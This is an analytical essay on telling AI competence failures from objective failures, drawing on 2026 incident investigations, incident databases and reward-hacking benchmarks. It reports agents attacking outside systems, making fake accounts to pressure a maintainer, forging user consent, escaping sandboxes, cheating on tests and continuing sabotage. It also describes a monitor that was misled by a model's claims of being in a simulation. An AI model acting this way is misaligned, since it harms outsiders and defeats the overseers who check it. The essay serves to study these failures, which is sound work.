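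But Opus 4.7 could easily have worked this out. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no such permission. In replays without those questions, it considered its permission only 1.5% of the time. The incident combines a mistake about permission with a willingness to attack without checking, so "mixed failure, potential" is a reasonable label.

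The internal research model did more to find out where it was, spending a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. It always stopped when its reasoning included a statement that the environment was real, so its belief affected its actions more than Mythos 5's seemed to. But the belief was also biased, because separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. This too looks like a mixed failure, graded "potential". The type of failure in the Opus 4.6 incident is undetermined until someone studies it in the same depth.

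These cases also show that the reasoning a model writes before it acts can mislead people and software. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results.

### The UK test with fake accounts

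The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%).

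In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. At first, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people.

AISI built simulated copies of the test and ran Mythos 5 in them. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling the model that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, being told otherwise should have lowered that rate.

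*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason to doubt that Mythos 5 simply misunderstood its situation. The model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

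One important objection is that the replay was a simulation, so the model might have disbelieved the statement that the person was real and treated it as part of the exercise. If so, an unchanged attack rate would be compatible with an honest belief that the person was not real. The model's own answers weaken this objection, because it often accepted that real people would be harmed. But it gave those answers when asked, and may not have considered the question while working on the task. "Objective failure, potential" is therefore a better label than "known".

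The result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's replay, in which an explicit statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. But Anthropic inserted its statement into a technical message about an internet connection, while AISI's statement was about a person, and the planned attacks were different. A replay can show how a model responds to one statement at one point in one task, but the model may respond differently in other situations.

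### How newer models behaved

Anthropic also built simulated exercises in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. In a test of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time. The rate was 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the AI system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

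The newer models did not improve in every situation. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's incident from just before the attack on its neighbours, Opus 5 went ahead with it almost every time, while Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75% of runs.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise someone is testing them. In AISI's replays, the newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. If they behaved better only because they noticed the test, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

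A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said that the environment was fake. They were right, and a model may reasonably think that it cannot hurt anyone in a simulation. The rate of attacks in a test could therefore be higher or lower than in real use, because a model might attack less if it thinks someone is watching, or more if it thinks the people in the test aren't real.

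Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because the models in the real incidents said the same thing and were wrong. A model that attacks whenever its surroundings seem fake is dangerous if it can't reliably tell whether they are.

#### Evidence from changing the training

Replay can show what triggered an action, but not why the model responded to it as it did. To study this, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. Its employees had found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic had released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

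In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a wider range of such exercises to a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training. This copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause.

In another experiment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that the result would depend more on willingness than skill. None of its current models attacked. Anthropic had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that learning to cheat on tasks can lead to break-ins. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents learned their behaviour in the same way, because they were different models with different training.

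### Human errors and impossible tasks

People made mistakes in all three cases, and those mistakes gave the agents the opportunity to attack and a reason to leave their assigned targets. OpenAI had a warning before the July attack. In June, its agents left messages in the shared package store, and one gained administrator access on the 26th. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, the agents were communicating through the new copy.

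Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own incidents, in which agents had internet access by accident, from AISI's, in which AISI had deliberately allowed it. But AISI had also made a configuration error. Cyber Daily reported that AISI's tasks had no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the agents towards more transgressive approaches. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had been unclear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

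Clearer instructions might have helped in some cases. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and Mythos 5 usually stopped when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read. This resembles DeepMind's shutdown result. But ambiguity cannot explain the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness and spent days trying to get around them.

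A way to give up might also have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's incident with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. During the real incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and used a command to stop, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the session running, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

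## Has the mix changed over time?

Nobody has published a count of competence and objective failures that was repeated the same way each year, so it is not known whether objective failures have become relatively more common. The break-ins of summer 2026 made objective failures famous, but a few well-investigated cases cannot show a trend.

Two existing series come close to measuring this change. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, which covers mainly press reports up to 2025, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability has fallen since 2021. The Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, which is based on posts on X from October 2025 onwards, has risen steeply. AI systems may now fail less from incompetence and more from pursuing the wrong objective, but these series are weak evidence for that because they use different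 sources and overlap by less than three months.

### A falling share in the MIT tracker

The tracker's language model assigns each incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) to one risk category. According to an earlier summary by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share in the category "lack of capability or robustness" had fallen every year since 2021. A later summary by the initiative confirms the decline up to 2025. It also reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that someone caused intentionally and the share mainly caused by a person instead of an AI system.

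These summaries give the direction of each trend but not its size. The AIID's yearly totals show how far the share of capability failures would have to fall before their *number* fell too. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, and 362 in 2025, according to the security company RockCyber, which cites Stanford University's annual AI Index. The 2023 total was therefore about 149. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents had been rising by 50% a year since 2022.

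The database's yearly total grew by a factor of about 2.4 between 2023 and 2025. The number of capability failures fell over that period only if their share of the total dropped by more than 59%, for example from 30% to below about 12%.

### How a share can fall while the count rises

A falling share can be misleading. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year and 400 in a later year.

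| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Competence failures | 40 | 80 |
| Objective failures | 4 | 16 |
| Other incidents, mostly misuse | 56 | 304 |
| Competence failures as a share of all incidents | 40% | 20% |
| Objective failures as a share of all incidents | 4% | 4% |
| Competence failures as a share of the two kinds | 91% | 83% |

Competence failures doubled in number, but their share of the total halved. Objective failures quadrupled and remained 4% of the total. Both shares are misleading because misuse grew faster than everything else.

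The last row answers the question about the mix because it excludes misuse. The share in that row falls by about 8 percentage points, compared with 20 points for the headline share. The MIT tracker has no category for objective failures, so it can't be used to calculate this row. Its nearest category, for AI systems that pursue their own goals, contained at most 8 of the 988 incidents counted earlier.

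### Other explanations for the MIT trend

New products that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the incidents in the tracker, and the number of these incidents has risen sharply since 2022. Scammers use these products to impersonate people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that most of the incidents it attributes to malicious actors in the last three years are frauds, scams or targeted attacks. This growth alone could have lowered the share of capability failures, as in the invented example.

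Anyone can check this explanation with the tracker's interactive chart, which has filters for intent, cause and the purpose of the system. If the capability share no longer falls when the chart shows only unintentional incidents caused by an AI system, the growth of misuse explains the trend.

As chatbots spread, competence failures could move from one category to another without becoming rarer. When a self-driving car fails to detect a barrier, the obvious category is lack of capability. When a chatbot invents a court case, the obvious category may be "false or misleading information", whose share has been rising since 2022, even though the chatbot may also have lacked the ability to do its job. The workplace study's shift from systems that were too fast to systems that were too imaginative may be another sign of the same change.

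Of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, 19 concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, slightly more than the 18 that concern vehicles, robots and other physical systems. To check this explanation, researchers would have to apply the working test to a sample of the "false or misleading" incidents from each year. That would be slow, but it requires no secret information.

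Journalists lose interest in failures that have become familiar. In late 2025 Damien Charlotin was adding several court cases a day to his database of invented legal material, while the AIID was recording about one incident a day across all kinds of failure. The AIID therefore left out most of the invented citations that courts were finding, and the share of such failures in the AIID is a poor measure of how often they happened.

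A count based on press reports can also rise simply because newspapers write more about AI. The OECD has observed that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The best check is to compare the press record with one that does not depend on journalists, such as court decisions or mandatory crash reports.

The AIID's editors often add old events when they research a subject, as they did with election videos in Kosovo. The 148 entries added from May to July 2026 include events from as early as January 2020 and at least 37 from 2025, equal to about a tenth of the AI Index's total of 362 incidents for that year. Recent years are therefore less complete than older ones, and a burst of work on one subject can change the mix for a year that seemed complete. A researcher can reduce the problem by counting only entries that editors added within,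 say, six months of the event.

**A changed classifier** is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least in part. According to *Incident Tracker* (2025), a note on the tracker's June 2025 update, the developer changed how the tool processes reports and then ran every incident through the new version, including those the old version had already classified. A switch of tools partway through the series therefore does not explain the decline up to that date.

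The same tool could still make different mistakes on incidents from different years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Claude Sonnet 4, the model then in use, and the team plans to reclassify the whole database. If the new model's classifications also show the capability share falling, the trend will be more credible.

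The pilot covered only 10 incidents, too few to settle much, and only two came from the domain that contains capability failures. The models did best on the causal labels, which include whether the harm was intentional, and all eight comfortably exceeded the level of agreement between the two experts. The rise in deliberate harm is therefore somewhat better supported than the fall in capability failures.

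### A rising count at the Observatory

The Observatory's figures cover periods of different lengths, so daily rates are easier to compare. The first two rows below come from the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. The rest come from Sina's account of a report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published on 28 August 2026.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
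| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The rate rose almost fivefold over the winter, then fell by June to about half its February and March level. It nearly doubled in July, as headlines reported, but this only returned it to its level of four months earlier. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

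Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the winter increase was far too large to be chance. Their statistical tests cannot identify its cause, though. The count depends on four things:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share that users post × share that the search finds

Only the second factor describes how AI systems behave. If each of the four factors rose by 49%, the count would rise by a factor of 4.9, as it did, but the systems would be only 49% more likely to misbehave in any one use.

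#### More use and more agents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list ten widely used models and agent frameworks released between November 2025 and March 2026, including OpenClaw and two versions of OpenAI's Codex. More people were probably using agents by the end of the study. An agent also has more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot, because it may take dozens of actions in one task and have access to files and accounts. More capable models are another possible cause.

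Outsiders can't check how much of the rise came from increased use. The developers know how many tasks their agents perform. Dividing each product's incidents by its tasks would show whether the rate had changed.

#### More posting

The study has a partial check on posting habits. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last. Posts that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction rose by a factor of only 1.3. If the first increase measures the growth in posting about misbehaving AI, it leaves a factor of about 2.9 for everything else.

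But the evidence may also have improved. Coding agents produce detailed text logs that are easy to screenshot. If users of coding agents replaced people who had only complained about chatbots, more posts would pass the study's threshold even if the systems behaved no worse.

News coverage could have a similar effect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and users who had read about it may have been quicker to post when their own agents did something odd. Comparing July's incidents with July's screened posts would show whether the two rose together. Checking a second platform would be better, because if posts on Reddit also fell by June and rose again in July, the pattern would be less likely to reflect the habits of X users.

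#### Changes in the search

A change of scoring model probably does not explain the winter increase, because the team describes using a single model to score the posts. The timing of collection may matter more. The Observatory began only in February 2026, so the team may have gathered posts from October several months late, after some users had deleted theirs. That would make the count for the first month too low.

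The search terms could also affect the count for the months after March. They include the names of AI products, so someone has to add names as companies release new products. Each addition can raise the count, and leaving out a popular new product would lower it. The Observatory could find out whether this matters by keeping a dated list of its search terms and rerunning the same search, with the same scoring model, over the whole period.

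### Does the Observatory's rise show a change in the mix?

Even if misbehaviour did become more frequent, the mix may not have changed. The Observatory counts only cases that look like objective failures, and ordinary errors may have risen just as fast.

The team's model also scored the posts that did not count as incidents. Researchers could draw a random sample of these posts from each month, pick out the genuine errors and measure how quickly their number grew. Both kinds of failure would then come from the same source, although the bias towards dramatic stories on X would remain.

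The incidents themselves also appear to be changing. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the researchers believe a growing proportion involve more severe deception and conflict with users' intentions. The August report's examples include agents that inserted fake user messages to simulate consent, and one that imitated its user's writing style to invent an order to delete a source code directory.

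Some cases of forged consent may be competence failures, although they look like strong evidence of a wrong objective because the agent seems to have known that it needed permission. A language model can continue a conversation by writing the user's next message as well as its own. If it then treats that message as real, it has confused its own words with the user's. The earlier study has a possible example, in which Claude wrote itself an approval to deploy a website and later attributed it to the user. The raw log would show who wrote the message, but not whether the agent had mistaken it for the user's.

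### What would a usable series look like?

To measure whether the mix has changed, coders would have to apply the same version of the working test to every year's incidents, ideally without knowing the dates, so that their expectations about newer systems did not affect the labels. They would also have to report misuse and undetermined cases separately. If records became more detailed over time, coders would label some cases as objective failures that they would previously have left undetermined, and the mix could appear to change even if the systems had not.

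The source has to stay the same too. The Observatory found 319 incidents in 32 days, nearly as many as the AIID's total for the whole of 2025. If the AIID began to accept those screenshots, its mix would change immediately. Disclosure by companies would have an even larger effect. If OpenAI and Anthropic published all the tens of thousands of episodes Parekh mentioned, objective failures would appear to rise sharply, although the events had already happened.

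Automated sources can also count the same events twice. The OECD monitor filed the news about the Observatory's record July as a separate incident, as it had done with the Observatory's study.

Small numbers also make a change hard to detect. Suppose the true share of competence failures among the two kinds fell from 91% to 83%, as in the invented example. A researcher would need about 300 classifiable failures from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The AIID had 362 incidents in total for 2025, and many were misuse or had too little detail to classify. Even a researcher who coded the whole database perfectly might miss a real change of this size.

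### Exposure and the example of robotaxis

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, or how much people use the system. For most AI systems, exposure data is private or exposure is hard to define. Robotaxis are a rare exception, because their operators log every mile and Waymo publishes its totals.

Suppose all the competence and objective failures in the invented table above came from robotaxis, which drove 10 million miles in the first year. The table below shows two possibilities for the later year.

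| Failures per million miles | First year (10 million miles) | Later year, if 20 million miles | Later year, if 40 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Objective | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Competence failures fall from 91% to 83% of the two kinds in both cases. If the cars drove 20 million miles, they became twice as likely per mile to pursue a wrong objective, which should worry a regulator. If they drove 40 million, they were no more likely per mile to do so than before and their competence had improved, which is good news. A regulator cannot tell from the mix alone which of these happened.

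An apparent doubling in the rate of objective failures might also be due to chance. The first year had only four, so the true rate that year could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0 per million miles.

For some failures, the best denominator is the number of hazards the cars encounter, such as road closures or stopped school buses, rather than total miles. Atherton's list includes robotaxis that entered flooded roads, light-rail tracks and closed construction zones, and a car can make each of these mistakes only where the hazard exists. When Waymo pauses its freeway rides, the number of its cars driving into closed freeway lanes should fall to zero, even if the software has not improved. Violations near school buses should similarly become rarer every summer, when schools close.

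AI agents need an equivalent measure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe it as the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. The total number of messages would be too broad, because most messages give an agent no chance to delete a database or forge an approval. A better denominator for ignored instructions would be the number of tasks in which the user prohibited something that would have helped the agent finish.

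The failure rate in security tests depends heavily on which tests people run and what they count. Anthropic's first review found about 2 break-ins for every 100,000 test runs, while the UK's AI Security Institute counted about 16 unsanctioned actions for every 100 attempts. The two organisations counted different things, and the institute's challenges had no apparent solution. If testers ran more challenges like those next year, the overall rate of objective failures would rise even if every model behaved as before.

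## Has scaling shifted the mix?

Scaling means making models more capable by giving them more computing power, training data, parameters or reasoning time. It could raise the share of objective failures even if models' objectives never got worse, because more capable models have fewer competence failures. Incident databases cannot show whether this has happened. Laboratory tests allow closer comparisons between models and suggest that training and the choice of task affect the mix of failures at least as much as capability does.

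### How better models could change the mix

Suppose a model fails at 10% of its tasks, 9% because it lacks the ability and 1% because it pursues the wrong objective. A more capable successor attempts the same tasks, and lack of ability makes it fail at only 1% of them. Its objectives are no better or worse.

| Situation | Competence failures | Objective failures | All failures | Objective share of failures |
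|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Better model, same tasks | 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Better model, harder tasks | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The better model fails a fifth as often, but half of its failures are objective failures. Someone who saw only the last column might think its objectives had become much worse.

The third row reflects the counterargument that people rarely keep giving a better model the same work. Once it can write a short program reliably, they ask for a long one, and then for changes to a system that thousands of people use. If they keep choosing tasks near the limit of its ability, competence failures return to 9% and the objective share to 10%.

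Both arguments depend on objective failures staying at 1%, which they may not. A model that can't finish a hard task honestly has more to gain by cheating. If objective failures rose to 4% on the harder tasks, the total failure rate would be 13%, and objective failures would make up 31% of it. But if better training reduced objective failures, their share could fall even while competence improved. The effect of scaling on the mix therefore depends on how the rates of competence and objective failures both change as models and tasks change.

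### What the "hot mess" experiments measured

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues tried to measure something close to this mix. They asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

One paper divides a model's error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another.

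error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction. The answers below are invented examples for a question whose correct answer is 10.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
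| 12 and 16, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 6 and 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues estimated variance by keeping each model fixed and asking it the same question repeatedly, collecting at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times.

Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so for those the team used a version of the formula for probabilities:

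expected error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here *y* is the correct answer, *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives the options in one sample, and *f̄* is a kind of average of those sets across all samples. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. For programming tasks, the team recorded which software tests each attempt passed and measured how far the attempt was from passing them all.

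The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. They also repaired real software (SWE-bench).

#### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more reasoning before answering. It was also higher when coding agents took more actions.

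Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, so the team also split the answers to each question into two halves by length of reasoning. Errors were less consistent in the half with longer reasoning, although both halves were about equally accurate. Telling the models to reason for longer made most of them slightly more consistent in their errors, perhaps because the models had more chance to notice mistakes. This effect was much smaller than the difference between the two halves.

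To study the effect of size, the team compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence held steady or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

In another experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the models learned where the procedure was heading sooner than they learned to follow it steadily.

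Combining several attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, without changing bias. This is useful for quiz questions, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting a database, which an agent cannot retry before the damage is done.

### Why consistency does not reveal the objective

Competence failures and objective failures can each be consistent or inconsistent, so bias is not a measure of objective failures, nor variance of competence failures.

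| | Same error each time | Different results each time |
|---|---|---|
| Competence failure | A robot that can't detect glass hits every glass shelter in its path | An agent sometimes types the wrong folder name |
| Objective failure | A health score always ranks patients by cost instead of need | An agent cheats in some runs and works honestly in others |

Mythos 5 belongs in the bottom right. In Anthropic's replays, it attacked in about 45% of runs despite signs that its target was real. Its behaviour had high variance across those runs, but the runs in which it attacked still look like objective failures.

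Hägele and colleagues get closer to the distinction when they divide bias again:

bias = bias from learning + bias from specification

Bias from specification is the gap between the objective developers intended and the one they used in training. Bias from learning is the average gap between the training objective and what the model does, so it includes both goal misgeneralisation and consistent inability.

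Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that bias from specification was negligible, so their experiments were very unlikely to find a failure like the health score's. They worry that when developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias would come to make up most of the error as more capable models reduce the other parts. The fall in competence failures from 9% to 1% follows the same pattern.

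#### Critics and replies

RobertM argued in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of "propensity", meaning an inclination to do what people want. The small models in the imitation experiment had high bias because they couldn't follow the procedure, not because they preferred a different goal.

He also pointed out that error-incoherence doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model that is almost always right can score near 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. He thought the paper's summary stressed the wrong results on model size, because in most experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller ones'.

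In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their blog post overstated the implications. In their revised post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They still defended their finding about longer tasks as extremely robust, and argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

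*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges even that finding. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, answers would vary more after long reasoning whichever model wrote them, and the pattern would be a property of the questions. This explanation fits the hot mess paper's finding that the pattern was nearly identical in Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

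The experiments support part of the reply about harder tasks. As people give models longer tasks, more of the errors will probably be inconsistent, and many of those will be slips. But the experiments do not show what share of errors came from a wrong objective, and the models tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026.

### Reward hacking across model generations

Tests of reward hacking come closer to measuring objective failures, but the results depend heavily on the test. When METR examined OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see how RE-Bench would score its work.

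Another test, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), gives a model instructions and software tests that contradict each other, so the model can pass the tests only by disregarding the instructions. This makes cheating easy to identify, but most real tasks, unlike these, have an honest solution.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI used AI judges to look for cheating in 3,810 passing runs on ordinary benchmarks. They counted a pass as reward hacking only if the record showed how the model got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected its score or was meant to.

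The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents have to fix problems in real software. Many models found the official fix in the project's git history, the record of its versions, which sometimes included versions from after the problem was solved.

| Developer | Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
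| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed the same 49 tasks. On 25 of them, the judges caught only Fable 5 cheating, and on 1 they caught only Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7, the older model, could therefore pass many of these tasks honestly, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for Fable 5's cheating.

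The rates then fell sharply. Part of the drop for Anthropic's models comes from Luo and colleagues counting only passed tasks, since a model that stops cheating may fail the task instead. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's cheating rate was 67%, still six times Fable 5.1's. The 12 lost passes suggest that some objective failures can become competence failures when a model stops cheating.

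Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in cheating to better alignment. They used existing runs in which not every model had the same access to the git history or the internet, so Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may have cheated less because they had fewer opportunities.

The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into honest passes, reward hacking and other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31 (a kappa of 0.54), and one of them was consistently harsher. The AI judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but those were probably the easy cases. Disagreement on this scale is unlikely to explain a rise from 24% to 73%, unless the judges treated the two models differently.

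#### The same runs as failures or successes

METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but that seems unlikely to have exaggerated the result.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time. According to a July 2026 eWeek report, the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Measuring capability from scores alone can therefore make an increase in cheating look like an increase in competence.

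#### Tests with no clear rise

In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five models cheated, but newer models did not cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other two OpenAI models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences among the three could easily be due to chance.

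GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68% of the tasks it passed in one test and in about 13% of runs in another. The two figures have different denominators, but they show why no single number can represent a model's tendency to cheat.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on tests they could not. More capable models had a smaller gap between the two scores, though even the best still had one. A smaller gap can mean that a model cheats less or that it writes better code. Weak models may write code that works only for the visible tests because they do not know how to build the whole system.

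#### Training and difficulty

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in training as well as size, so comparisons between generations do not isolate the effect of scaling. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes a more informative comparison of two closely related models, only one of which had extensive reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results). That model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, exploited flaws in its tasks in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other.

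Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the most tasks in the published comparison and had a cheating rate of zero. A model could therefore be highly capable without cheating on that test, and the kind of training seems to have mattered more than capability.

Thaman also found higher rates on harder versions of the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that attempts to cheat were rare on easy problems and that more models tended to make them on harder ones. These results weaken the assumption that objective failures stay at 1% when people hand over harder work. The reply to the first argument may therefore be only partly right, because harder tasks can add objective failures as well as bring back competence failures.

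### Can alignment training keep up?

The best evidence that objective failures can fall while capability rises comes from Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models. The company placed them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent, and deliberately weakened its barriers. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reported these results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

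The rate fell by a factor of about 12.6. As the title suggests, the newer model was the better hacker, so a loss of skill does not explain the drop. If objective failures in the first example fell by the same factor while competence failures fell from 9% to 1%, the objective share would drop from 10% to about 7%. Alignment training that works this well could cancel the effect of scaling on the mix.

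The sandbox result may overstate the improvement in real use. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

Newer models can also improve in one behaviour while getting worse in another. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and that both refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. AISI could not rule out that the models had noticed they were being tested, and it tried only a limited number of scenarios.

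### Strong models still make ordinary mistakes

Two evaluations from November 2026 show that capable models were still failing at work they were trying to do properly, so competence failures had not become rare.

Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The average for those five fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions. A user who tries a model once may therefore overestimate its reliability.

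Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. These perception errors are competence failures by the working test, because a model with better perception would have answered correctly. The exam exaggerates how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use, since the researchers developed its questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

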